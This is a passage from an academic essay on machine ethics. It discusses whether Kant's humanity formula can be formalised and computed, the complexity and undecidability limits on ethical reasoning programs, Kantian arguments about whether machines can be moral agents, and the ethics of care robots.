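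Other philosophers reject the idea of a moral code. John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could reduce a reasonable adult's moral outlook to rules. However subtle the code, people would sooner or later meet cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong" (quoted in the philosopher John Danaher's 2015 blog post *Should we stop killer robots*). McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to count up in twos. After 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher's instructions and examples do not rule out his reading. People agree about how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as the same. This may be true of human understanding, but the example is awkward to use against machines, since even a pocket calculator can add two reliably.

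Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, argues that moral judgement does not need general principles, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. That something looks red is usually a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Keeping a secret from somebody usually counts against an action, but it counts in favour when planning a surprise party. Using a person *merely* as a means does seem always to count against an action. A particularist can reply that this is only because "merely" already excludes the acceptable cases, and that people decide case by case which those are.

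A rule-writer can put the exceptions into the rule, so the dispute is over whether the list of exceptions ever ends. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith ask particularists to explain how anyone learns moral words. Children hear a limited number of examples, then apply "cruel" or "unfair" to new cases in ways that other people can predict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be astonishing if the cases had nothing in common. A follower of McDowell can answer that only someone who shares the moral outlook can see what the cases have in common. Either way, people learn from examples how to apply these words to new cases, and many programs also learn from examples.

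### Murder described as the destruction of cells

Herman's point about salience has a precise counterpart in Olson's logic. The logic forbids Karli to murder her rival Jan for a job, because under the universal law somebody would murder Karli too, but it might permit the same act described as destroying a collection of cells. Working through the definitions explains how. Let `c` be the cells that make up Jan's body, and keep Karli's purpose the same:

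```
First description:   Does(karli, murder(jan))
Universal law:       everyone who wants a job over a rival murders that rival

Second description:  Does(karli, destroy(c))
Universal law:       everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys
                     some collection of cells
```

When the logic universalises a maxim, it replaces anything named only in the action with "some". The second law therefore requires only that everyone destroy some cells or other, which people can do by peeling a carrot. Nobody has to murder Karli, so the contradiction that ruled out her plan disappears. Telling the program that destroying `c` kills Jan does not restore the contradiction, because the law still doesn't require anyone to destroy `c`.

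Karli's second description is true, but it leaves out what matters most. Olson compares the problem to the tragedy of Oedipus, who killed a man on the road without knowing it was his father. Unlike Oedipus, Karli knows the relevant fact and omits it, so a programmer could require every maxim to mention each person the agent expects to kill, injure or deceive. This requirement is a simple rule of moral salience. It works because the programmer already knew that death, injury and deception matter, and it requires the program to recognise persons. It also would not cover an agent who planned to humiliate Jan until the programmer added humiliation to the list.

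### From uncodifiable judgement to machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn these doubts about codes into an argument against autonomous weapons. As Danaher reconstructs it, a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, that is, reducible to a complete list of principles. Nobody can reduce it to such a list, so no machine can exercise moral judgement. Purves and colleagues leave open what judgement requires instead, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views about cases until they fit together. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, and cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never capture people's tacit knowledge. They say that their claims, if true, hold "in every possible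 world where there are minds and morality". Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

Danaher replies that programmers don't have to write the principles down. In machine learning, the machine draws its own generalisations from a large set of examples. Programmers might one day also copy how a human brain works onto a computer. Danaher finds it plausible that moral judgement can't be codified but "wouldn't bet [his] life on it", and warns that confident claims about what AI can never do have tended to fail.

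The reply works because "codifiable" has two meanings. It can mean that someone could state the rules in words fully enough for a reader without moral judgement to apply them. It can also mean that some finite computation would produce the right verdicts. McDowell and Dancy argue against codes of the first kind. To exclude machines, Purves and colleagues would have to show that no such computation exists either, and the failure of written codes is poor evidence for that. Nobody has written down a rule that covers every handwritten 7, yet banks have long used software that reads the numbers on cheques. That software is an algorithm made up of many stored numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them.

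Some ways of sorting cases are beyond any program. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give the standard counting argument. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The ways of dividing all possible inputs into two groups are too many to number, so most of them have no program. Sorting cases by their correct moral verdicts might conceivably be one of these. But any finite collection of cases has a program, even if it is just a long list of answers, and no human being has judged more than a finite number of cases.

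Learning from examples has its own drawbacks. A learned classifier reproduces the mistakes in its training examples, and McDonald notes that neural networks that usually do well can fail badly on certain inputs. Particularists expect unfamiliar combinations of facts to matter most, and nobody has checked the classifier's answers in those cases. Experiments are needed to find out how well it does, and researchers now run them on language models. Unlike Lindner and Bentzen's model, the classifier may also reach the verdicts of the humanity formula without containing any statement of the formula that an engineer could read.

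Purves and colleagues also consider whether a weapon without moral judgement might still do less wrong than a soldier. In Danaher's illustration, a slow but conscientious soldier picks the wrong target 20% of the time and the machine only 5%. Purves and colleagues answer that in war it matters whether an agent acts for the right reasons. No error rate could refute this claim, because it concerns the agent's grasp of those reasons.

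### Verdicts that a program can always calculate

Once a program has its concepts and a description of the case, it still has to compute a verdict. HERA can always do this because its models are finite and no variable depends on itself. To apply Reading 1 of Lindner and Bentzen's rule to a model with 100 variables, it needs at most about 10,100 but-for tests, 100 to find what the action causes and 10,000 to find what causes each possible goal. Each test recalculates at most 100 equations, so the total is about a million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes almost at once.

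Better definitions can require more computation. For example, Halpern's notion of an "actual cause" covers cases that the but-for test misses. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves that, under a definition of harm built on this notion, deciding whether an event harmed someone is exactly as hard as deciding whether it was an actual cause. A program must find a suitable combination of variables to change and show that no smaller combination would work. It can always finish because the number of combinations is finite, but that number may double with each variable added to the model.

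Plans increase the computation needed in a similar way. Lindner and colleagues measured how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a plan against each of several principles.

| Principle | What the program must check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | whether any action carries a "bad" label | grows in step with the length of the plan |
| No harm | whether skipping any selection of actions would have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
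| No instrumental harm | whether a harm serves the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | the previous test, with four easy ones | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | whether any reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's | whether any plan would have avoided a harm | PSPACE-complete |

If a plan fails a co-NP-complete test, someone can prove it quickly by pointing to the selection that makes the difference. If the plan passes, the program may have to check every selection. When 20 actions each bring about the same harm, there are roughly a million selections to check. With 60 actions there are more than a billion billion, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 37 years. Most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this growth in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. To prove that testing a plan against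 the utilitarian principle is this hard, Lindner and colleagues take any planning puzzle and add a bonus that the agent can earn only by solving it. Deciding whether a simple plan that ignores the bonus is the best available then requires deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

The deontological check is fast because the modeller has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, so its speed does not show that Kantian ethics takes little computation. The closest principle to the humanity formula is the ban on instrumental harm, and a Kantian rule for plans would need a similar test for means. How the researcher formalises a theory greatly affects its computational complexity. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found deontology and consequentialism equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*,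 contrast this result with the gap that Lindner and colleagues later reported.

Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a small simulation in which programs repeatedly faced ten kinds of situation. One program tried every action and then, at each later decision, searched its results for the best one. Another saved the best action as a rule once it had found it, and did equally well with a twentieth of the computation. It needed less computation because it never re-evaluated its rules, so if a situation had changed in a way it didn't detect, it would have kept taking the same action.

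Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, extends this kind of analysis to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, reports that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Perfection here means meeting a theory's ideal in every case, so an imperfect machine can still be very good, as chess programs are. But approximation suits some principles better than others. A delivery route that is nearly the shortest is good enough, whereas a plan that nearly avoids using someone merely as a means still does so. A Kantian machine that was short of time would do better to reject any plan it could not finish checking, and to prefer plans simple enough to check.

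### When "permitted" means that no contradiction exists

Olson's logic has a more serious limit than slowness because it includes first-order logic, which can express statements about everyone or someone without listing them. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set implies a contradiction. A program can work through all possible proofs in order, so it will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the program may search for ever, and after an hour without a result the user cannot tell whether a contradiction exists.

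Olson's test permits a maxim if it produces no contradiction. Given enough time, a program can therefore confirm that a forbidden maxim is forbidden, but there will always be permitted maxims that it cannot confirm are permitted. Olson adds a default that treats a maxim as impermissible if the system cannot prove it permissible. The system cannot always establish that no proof exists, so in practice an engineer would have to set a time limit on the search.

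How the program classifies a maxim when time runs out is then a moral choice. Suppose a care robot considers telling a patient her test results to reassure her, and the program runs out of time testing both the maxim of telling her and the maxim of not telling her. If unfinished tests count as failures, both maxims are forbidden. Since Olson's logic makes an action obligatory when omitting it is forbidden, the robot would have a duty to tell her and a duty not to tell her. Counting unfinished tests as passes avoids this conflict, but it permits any wrongful maxim whose contradiction takes too long to find.

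Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) also relies on missing proofs. In its formal version of double effect, an action is "not forbidden" if the system cannot prove that the agent ought to refrain from it, and the agent counts as not intending a bad effect if the system cannot prove that it does. Besides the problem of endless searches, this makes an action easier to approve when the system knows less. A system that knows almost nothing about a weapon's aims can prove almost nothing about them, so it finds no bad intentions.

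Programmers can avoid undecidability by limiting what the logic can express. If the model contains a fixed list of people and actions, the program can check every combination and will always finish, though perhaps slowly. However, "everyone" then means only the people on the list, which falls short of a principle about all rational beings.

### A robot guard and a railway switch

Englert and colleagues use the same mathematics to construct a moral dilemma. An engineer with a history of sabotage delivers software for a railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software will never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody if some input would make it send one there. There is one right choice, the robot has all the information and chance plays no part. Yet no program can make the right choice for every piece of software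 she might have written.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program as its input and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code. D runs for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. If D receives its own code, it therefore stops only if H answered that it would not, and runs for ever only if H answered that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

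This applies to the switch if the engineer hides another program, B, inside her software. When the software receives an input of length *n*, it runs B for *n* steps and diverts the trolley if B has stopped by then. No single test takes long. But some input diverts the trolley if and only if B eventually stops, and no program can determine this for every B. If the software is dangerous, the robot will eventually find an input that diverts the trolley by trying longer and longer ones. If the engineer is innocent, she may stay in custody for life while the tests continue.

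The theorem is sound, but it concerns a fact about software rather than the moral question. The robot can determine how to treat a saboteur and how to treat an honest engineer, but not which of them it is dealing with. Englert and colleagues also make the right choice depend on whether the software is dangerous, regardless of what the guard has reason to believe. Kant's formula judges maxims, so if a guard releases someone after a careful search, finding a trap later does not make the guard's maxim bad.

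The robot also has only two options. A sensible guard would let the engineer go and refuse to install her software until she proved it safe. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers of real systems supply a proof that a computer can check. A program can always check a finished proof, even though it has no general method for finding one.

They grant that such cases may be rare and artificial, and add that even defining a typical program is surprisingly hard. They worry more about how people will use the result. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of suspicious convoys and may use deadly force only if the code is malicious. A government whose drone killed innocent passengers could excuse itself by citing a theorem showing that some errors are unavoidable.

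### Whether people are any better off

Englert and colleagues make no claim about how well a human guard would do. People and robots can both fail in their simpler dilemmas, for example by shooting a saboteur without knowing that the switch has rusted solid. If human thinking is a kind of computation, the halting problem limits people too. Some philosophers deny that it is, but nobody has shown that a person can solve the halting problem, and programmers who read code by hand often miss bugs. Complexity is also a problem for people, who would take far longer than a computer to go through a million selections of harmful effects.

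Stenseke therefore thinks these results can inform theories of human morality, because a theory cannot reasonably require people to solve problems they are unable to solve. Kant would have had a different reason to agree. He thought ordinary people could tell what duty requires without special learning, so an interpretation of his formula that required a billion billion checks would probably be wrong.

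The limits matter more for machines in one practical respect, because copies of a program share its mistakes. Suppose a million care robots each make a hundred decisions a day, and their common program goes wrong once in ten million decisions. They would make ten wrong decisions a day, and anyone who learned what triggered one could trigger the same mistake in every home with the robot.

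## Whether respect requires a moral agent

Even if engineers built a care robot whose conduct always conformed to the humanity formula, many Kantians would deny that it respected anyone, because they think respect takes an agent who understands what people are owed and acts for that reason. Some of their arguments depend on Kant's theory of free will, which most philosophers reject, but others could persuade people who don't accept that theory.

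### Acting from duty

Kant distinguished acting *from duty*, which is doing what is right because it is right, from acting merely *in conformity with duty*. His self-interested shopkeeper acts only in conformity with duty, and so does a kind man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant praised such kindness but denied that it had moral worth, since the man's enjoyment only happens to lead him to the right act. If grief deadened his sympathy and he still helped others because it was his duty, his help would have moral worth for the first time.

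Duty applies only to beings that can be tempted. God's will, which Kant called holy, always agrees with the moral law, so God has no duties. Human beings experience the same law as a command because they often want something else. Suppose a woman is about to take the credit for a colleague's work and realises that this would wrong him. On Kant's account, this realisation makes her feel respect for the moral law. The feeling is painful because it humbles her, but also uplifting because her own reason has overcome her ambition.

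In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant lists four moral feelings: pleasure or displeasure at whether our acts agree with the law, conscience, love of other people, and self-respect. Nobody can have a duty to acquire them, because a being without them could not make sense of duty.

Ware (2014) points out a puzzle in this account. Kant insists that moral motivation comes from a feeling of respect, but also that acting out of respect is simply recognising the law's authority. A machine might conceivably recognise that authority without having the feeling. Kant also says that the respect we owe to other *people* is a maxim of limiting our self-esteem by their dignity, not a mere feeling. A lack of feelings would therefore prevent a machine from showing this kind of respect only if having a maxim also requires feelings.

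### The argument from moral feelings

In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Dieter Schönecker argues that practical reason, the power to recognise the good and to will it, cannot be artificial. He thinks Kantians can prove this quickly, because morality requires freedom from natural causes and the laws of physics determine what a computer does. Adding randomness would not make the computer free, because for Kant a free agent determines itself by a law, and random behaviour does not follow one.

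Schönecker then develops a separate argument:

1. A being that can be tempted experiences the moral law as a command.
2. Such a being can recognise that the command binds it only through the feeling of respect.
3. Computers have no feelings.
4. So a computer cannot recognise that the moral law binds it, and has no practical reason.

This argument concerns only the law's authority. Reason works out what the law requires by testing maxims, and Schönecker thinks a machine could run such a test.

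*Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* argues that, for Kant, people recognise the moral law's authority through reason rather than feeling, and that respect is the humbling effect of this recognition. If so, a being without feelings might still recognise that the law binds it.

Schönecker acknowledges that God is also a problem for the argument. A holy will wills the good without needing a feeling of respect, so practical reason can apparently exist without moral feelings. Schönecker replies that God has a will and computers do not, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states are not about anything. He admits that this claim about computers' states is highly disputed. If it is true, though, computers lack practical reason whether or not they feel, because they have no will, and the argument from feelings is unnecessary.

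Schönecker supports the premise that computers have no feelings with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so the physical facts must have left something out. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one. The thought experiment does not support this last claim. Mary knew all the physical facts and still did not know what seeing red is like, although other people do see red. Someone who knew everything about how a computer works could miss its feelings in the same way, if it had any.

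Schönecker concedes that if minds evolved from matter, a computer could in principle have one. He considers this very unlikely because computers are primitive compared with living cells, and he sees no more reason to think a computer has a mind than to think a sewing machine does. But complexity is a poor guide to whether something has a mind. Large neural networks contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which makes them far more complex than sewing machines but doesn't show that they feel anything.

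None of the four steps refers to freedom. Kant's theory of freedom is used only in the further claim that even a computer with feelings could not feel *respect*, because respect comes from reason and reason is not part of nature. Someone who rejects that claim can still accept the rest of the argument, but must treat the existence of machine feelings as an open question.

### The argument from autonomy

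In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, another chapter of the same book, Benossi and Bernecker consider robots with the full range of human abilities. They first doubt two popular reasons for denying that such robots could be moral agents, one of which is that robots lack emotions. But psychopaths can be responsible for what they do even though their emotional lives are stunted, and babies have plenty of emotions without being responsible for what they do.

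The other reason is that robots could not have chosen otherwise. Benossi and Bernecker answer with a case in the style of Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has built a device that will make Jones decide to kill Smith if he wavers. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so Black never uses the device. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet many philosophers hold him responsible.

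Kant's standards are stricter, and Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots fail them:

1. A moral agent has either a holy will or a will like a human being's, which can conflict with reason.
2. A robot's will would not be holy, since its rule to protect life could conflict with its rule to keep passengers comfortable.
3. An agent with a will like a human being's must be free, must make the moral law binding on itself, and must have moral feelings.
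4. Robots meet none of these conditions.
5. So robots are not moral agents.

The demand for freedom depends entirely on Kant's theory. He held that earlier natural causes cannot determine a free act, and he called it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that an act is free whenever its causes lie inside the agent. By this standard human beings look unfree too, since physical causes determine what their brains do. Kant answered that human beings also exist outside the order of natural causes, where nobody can observe them. If so, examining a robot's circuits cannot show that it lacks such freedom. A Kantian can reply that people's awareness of their duties gives them grounds to regard themselves as free, but that we have no similar grounds for regarding a robot as free. This is a good reason to doubt that robots are free, but it does not prove that they are not.

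The requirement that agents bind themselves could hold even without Kant's theory. A vegetarian and her dinner guest may eat the same meal, but only the vegetarian is holding herself to a rule. Following Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, Benossi and Bernecker say that autonomous people need not have invented the moral law, as long as its binding force comes from them. They think robots blindly follow rules that come from what Kant called "an alien hand", whether those rules are programmed or learned.

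The origin of a robot's rules cannot settle the matter, because children also get most of their rules from other people. The objection that robots follow rules blindly is more serious, and it recalls Cummins's distinction between executing a rule and believing it. This objection clearly applies to HERA, which cannot reconsider the rule it computes. It is harder to show that it applies to every possible robot, and Benossi and Bernecker do little more than say that the alternative is implausible.

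### Whether anyone may build a Kantian machine

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked whether Kant's ethics would allow anyone to build a Kantian machine in the first place. His argument, which White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, reconstructs in order to answer it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and so able to act wrongly.
2. Such an agent has dignity, so nobody may treat it merely as a means.
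3. People who build moral machines want tools that serve human purposes and never act wrongly.
4. So if they built a Kantian moral agent, they would be treating it merely as a means.

A machine that could not disobey would not be a Kantian agent. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that could not hold its fire when given a sound order to shoot. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* similarly concludes that a genuinely moral robot would have to be capable of immoral behaviour, so we can morally want only a robot that simulates moral behaviour.

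The premise that a moral agent must be able to act wrongly rests on Kant's view of freedom and duty in human beings. Even Kant does not apply it to every good will, since he holds that God's will cannot go wrong. The premise about dignity depends on much less of his theory. If a machine could set its own ends and choose means to them, many people who reject Kant's account of free will would still think it wrong to own that machine the way we own appliances.

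Tonkens's weakest step is inferring from the builders' motives that building the machine wrongs it. Some parents have had children because they wanted help on the farm. They wrong a daughter if they then treat her only as a farmhand, but it is much less clear that they used her by having her, since she did not yet exist. Engineers could likewise build a Kantian agent and let it go its own way. Tonkens assumes that they would not want to give machines rights like those of human beings. He may be right, but their reluctance does not make the project wrong. White even argues that morality requires people to create fully autonomous machines and grant them such rights.

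Benossi and Bernecker argue that the more a robot resembles a person, the less useful it becomes, because it is wrong to exploit persons. They also argue that it is permissible to keep robots from becoming moral agents. Doing this to a child would be gravely wrong, but we can will a world in which everybody does it to robots, and it need not disrespect human reason. If they are right, engineers can avoid Tonkens's dilemma by building machines that are not moral agents and are not meant to be.

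### Constraints without agency

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems have no free will or autonomy and cannot act from duty, but denies that this prevents them from following Kantian principles. Parents can teach a child to tell the truth long before the child understands why lying is wrong. Banks can likewise hold software to a standard without blaming it when it overpays somebody.

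Talbot and colleagues argue that rules of duty, unlike rules about consequences, make sense only for moral agents. Sanwoolu replies that designers can make a machine observe moral constraints without anyone holding it morally accountable. This seems right, since an engineer can build a robot to follow the rule "Do not deceive patients" even if nobody would blame the robot for a lie.

Sanwoolu's choice of constraint is less convincing. Sanwoolu wants AI systems to apply the formula of universal law, partly because the other formulas seem to require rationality and a will, and relies on the view that all the formulas give the same results. On the usual readings they do not, as the footbridge case suggests. There is also no need to avoid the humanity formula. Apart from duties to oneself, it protects the rational nature of the person affected by an action, so a robot does not need humanity of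 its own to comply with it, for example by leaving Ruth's porridge alone.

### Duties of right

Kant's own moral theory judges some conduct without regard to motive, and Ava Thomas Wright applies this part of it to machines in "Rightful Machines", also in the 2022 collection. Kant divided moral duties into duties of virtue, which nobody may force others to fulfil, and duties of right, which others may enforce. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so a builder who finishes a job solely because he fears a lawsuit has done everything his contract requires. A machine can therefore conform fully to duties of right without having any motive.

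Wright argues that these duties are also easier to program, because public law makes them precise. A legal duty to give assistance at the scene of a car accident, for example, leaves much less to judgement than a general duty to help others. These duties also make Tonkens's problem less serious. If machines ever became free, installing a system that forced them to be virtuous would violate their freedom, but forcing them to respect other people's rights might not, since people may enforce duties of right against anyone.

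Laws sometimes conflict by accident. Suppose one bylaw requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic rules out contradictory obligations, so it cannot represent the driver's situation. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of two contradictory laws, and Kant thought that people can live together rightfully only if a public authority settles such conflicts. Wright therefore prefers logics that can represent the conflict but require someone to resolve it.

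This approach also handles the footbridge case better than the universal law test did. The heavy man has a legal right not to be killed for other people's benefit, while rescuing the five is only a duty of virtue. Wright holds that duties of right take priority. The driver of a runaway trolley, however, faces a conflict between legal duties, because he must not run over anyone on either track. Wright thinks the law must settle that conflict, and until it does, the driver may reasonably kill as few people as possible.

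Kant says that people have a right to freedom because of their humanity, so duties of right cover some of what the humanity formula requires, but not all of it. The gangster who pays for his coffee infringes nobody's rights, whatever he thinks of the barista. The prosperous man who ignores other people's hardship doesn't infringe anyone's rights either, unless a law requires him to help.

### Responding to the right reasons

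Some philosophers would say that a machine could do more than conform. White describes a modest version of this view, which Thomas Powers calls "limited behaviorism". It treats right acts as equivalent whether a human being or a machine performs them. Kant's shopkeeper would pass that test. A stronger, functional view is that an agent acts for the right reasons if it reliably responds to those reasons, whatever it is made of. The shopkeeper fails this test if he would overcharge a child when he was sure nobody would find out, because his prices then depend on his reputation and not on what he owes the child.

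Engineers can look for the same difference in a machine. A robot that stops washing a patient when she objects may only be avoiding a penalty for complaints. Engineers can remove the penalty and repeat the trial, and if the robot still stops, it is responding to the objection. They can also test whether it stops when she objects in a language that it can interpret but its supervisors cannot.

These tests do not depend on whether the robot was trained with penalties. Many people learned honesty from parents who punished lies, and now tell the truth even when lying would be safe.

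A Kantian may answer that no series of tests can rule out every ulterior motive, though this is equally true of tests on people. A deeper criticism is that even a robot that responded perfectly to people's objections would not stop *because it is right* to stop. To do that, it would have to see an objection as a reason it must accept, and not just as a signal that makes it stop.

Functionalists can reply that seeing something as a reason also consists in what a system does, namely weighing it against other reasons, applying it to new cases, explaining it, and correcting itself after going wrong. Schönecker would presumably call this an imitation, because the robot does not feel bound. Kant's texts do not clearly favour either side, for the reason Ware identifies. A functional account might capture respect if respect consists in recognising the law's authority, but not if it is essentially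 something felt.

### Expression, verdict, guidance and grasp

None of these arguments counts against expressing the humanity formula in a formal language or reaching its verdicts on outward acts. But if a robot has no will, it has no maxims, so the formula can judge only the maxims of the people who build and use the robot. The robot could still classify other people's maxims, much as a doctor can diagnose an illness she does not have.

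The principle can causally guide a robot that has no feelings or free will. Kant expected more of a rational being, which acts on its own *idea* of a law, but even causal guidance involves grasping the principle.

The arguments are therefore about grasp. They give good reasons to deny that a program like HERA has it, but they do not prove that every possible machine lacks it, because each depends either on Kant's theory of freedom or on a disputed claim that machines cannot feel, will anything or bind themselves. If Ruth's robot lacks grasp, relatives who leave her care to it would still have to make her ends their own, however well it behaved.

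## Care robots and the demand for respect

Ruth is competent, and her refusal of the medicine is clear. Many people who need care are in a weaker position. A man with dementia may agree to a wash at nine and resist it at ten. A woman who cannot get out of bed alone may accept treatment she dislikes because she is afraid of being a nuisance. In such cases it is hard to tell what the person has consented to, and the carer has a great deal of power over them.

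Much of the value of care also lies in how the carer gives it. *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care* (Coghlan, 2021) draws on a distinction between tasks with an outside goal, such as moving a patient from bed to chair, and activities that are valuable in themselves, such as making eye contact with someone who is frightened. A nurse can do both at once by reassuring an anxious man while she washes him. If a machine washed him instead, he might get just as clean, but nobody would reassure him.

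### What care robots do

Most care robots in use or development by 2021 did narrow jobs. RIBA, a large machine with a bear-like face, lifts people onto beds and wheelchairs. Care-O-bot fetches things, My Spoon feeds people who cannot feed themselves, and ElliQ reminds its owner to take pills or talk to a friend. Paro, a furry robot seal, responds to stroking with apparent pleasure, and care homes use it to comfort people with dementia.

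Robot butlers that could look after someone at home were still prototypes when Misselhorn (2024) discussed them in *Machine Ethics in Care*. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) write in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that no robot could yet help a frail person from bed to the toilet, clean her and return her safely to bed.

It also matters whether a human carer is present. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, distinguish robot-assisted care, where a nurse uses a lifting machine, from robot-based care, where the machine deals with the patient directly. In teleoperated care, a nurse controls the robot remotely. They cite reviews suggesting that social robots can reduce loneliness, agitation and anxiety, but warn that high-quality studies are rare.

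### Sparrow's nursing home

The best-known case against care robots, Sparrow's *Robots in aged care* (2015), opens with an imagined windowless nursing home near his university in Melbourne. Beds turn the residents over, a machine that is part octopus and part car wash bathes them, and relatives "visit" through a robot with a screen. Robot companions chat all day. No human visitor has entered the building for five years, and the residents seem happy.

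Sparrow thinks this would be a terrible future, for reasons that amount to the following argument:

1. Good care includes respect and recognition, even for people who would not notice their absence.
2. Only a being with an inner life, capable of relationships in which each side is vulnerable to the other, can give respect or recognition.
3. Robots are not such beings.
4. So people whose only carers are robots lack something that good care includes, however happy they are.

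Recognition means being acknowledged as a particular person and a valued member of a community. Respect, which Sparrow associates with Kant, means that a person's ends count as much as everyone else's. An insult denies someone recognition, while an assault fails to respect them.

The first premise is plausible. Nobody would approve of a care home that kept its residents happy with morphine, so happiness cannot be all that matters. Kantians have a further reason to accept the premise, because a person's dignity does not depend on whether she notices how others treat her.

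The third premise raises the questions about feeling and agency that divide Kantians over machines in general. Robots can recognise people in a more limited sense. Laitinen and colleagues suggest that a robot could always remember that John's feet need lotion twice a day and that Ella drinks only from a glass. Ella might then get more personal care from the robot than from a hurried nurse who has never met her. But the robot can store these facts without having any view about whether Ella matters.

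Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that every use of a care robot deprives somebody of respect. Nobody objects to a walking frame because it does not respect its owner. The patient needs respect from somebody, but it need not come from the thing that lifts or feeds her. Sparrow partly accepts this, saying in a note that when a person chooses a robot's help, the people who honour her choice provide the respect.

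We therefore need to ask separately whether the robot respects the patient, whether the people who deploy it do, and whether the patient gets the treatment that respect requires. An example from Felber and colleagues shows that the answers can differ. Anna, who visits her grandmother every week, buys her a humanoid robot called Pepper. Anna has helped her grandmother if the robot keeps her alert and gives them more to talk about, but has let her down if Anna treats it as an excuse to stop visiting. Pepper does not respect anyone in either case, though it may behave the same way in both.

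Good intentions do not guarantee proper treatment either. A care home's managers might choose a bathing robot with the residents' agreement and test it carefully, but a fault could still make it continue bathing a woman shouting at it to stop. The managers respected her, but she did not get the treatment that respect requires.

### Who decides to use the robots

Sparrow's more practical worry is that care homes will use robots to replace staff. Suppose a robot saves a nurse an hour a day. Her employer can let her spend that hour with the residents or stop paying for it, and Sparrow expects most employers to stop paying. An earlier paper, *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), noted that staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. It also cited official figures from 1999 showing that older Australians who lived alone spent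 over 79% of their waking hours by themselves. For some of them, the cleaner's visit might provide the only conversation of the day, and a robot vacuum cleaner would remove the reason for the visit.

This argument depends on how owners and governments behave, not on what robots can feel, since a better dishwasher could have the same effect. Rules could therefore weaken it, for example by requiring a minimum number of staff hours per resident, but it is still a strong objection to introducing robots without them.

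Sparrow doubts that patients' consent to a robot settles the matter. A woman who must choose between a robot's help and no bath will probably choose the robot, and people tend to adapt to what is available. Her choice does little to justify never having offered her a nurse. Sparrow also points out that designers shape what users can do by deciding which activities a robot supports. Those designers are often engineers at wealthy institutions, while the users may be isolated and frail. If nobody asks the users what they want, their ends hardly count equally, even if they later agree to have the robot.

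### Duties for people, norms for machines

Laitinen and colleagues offer a way to judge a robot's conduct without deciding whether it can respect anyone. Unlike a human being, a robot that is not a moral agent has no duties, but there are still norms for how it *ought to be*, just as a clock ought to show the right time. A care robot ought to be built so that it does not injure people, block their choices or interfere with their thinking. It also ought to help them meet their needs, act on their decisions and think for themselves. If it fails, its makers, sellers, owners and users are to blame, as are the legislators who allowed it.

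Laitinen and colleagues also distinguish violating someone's dignity from neglecting it. A robot that holds a patient down violates her dignity. If a robot brings her dinner every evening in a home where nobody ever talks to her, it doesn't violate her dignity, but it is part of a system that neglects her. They think that robots alone would always neglect people, because people need someone to care about them as well as something to take care of them. They add that this matters less for a patient who has plenty of company at other times.

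The norms also cover positive help, which HERA's rule about means and ends largely reduced to whether a goal benefits somebody. Laitinen and colleagues describe a care-home resident who could no longer move around by herself but kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where everything should go. She still made the decisions, although her friend carried them out. A robot that followed her instructions would further her ends in much the same way, and she could change her mind repeatedly without feeling like a burden.

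However, the norms often conflict. A robot that lets a frail man walk to the kitchen supports his choices but also increases his risk of falling. Laitinen and colleagues say that carers can err by allowing too much risk or by insisting on too much safety, but they give no rule for finding the balance, so an engineer would have to get one from somewhere else.

### Comfort and deception

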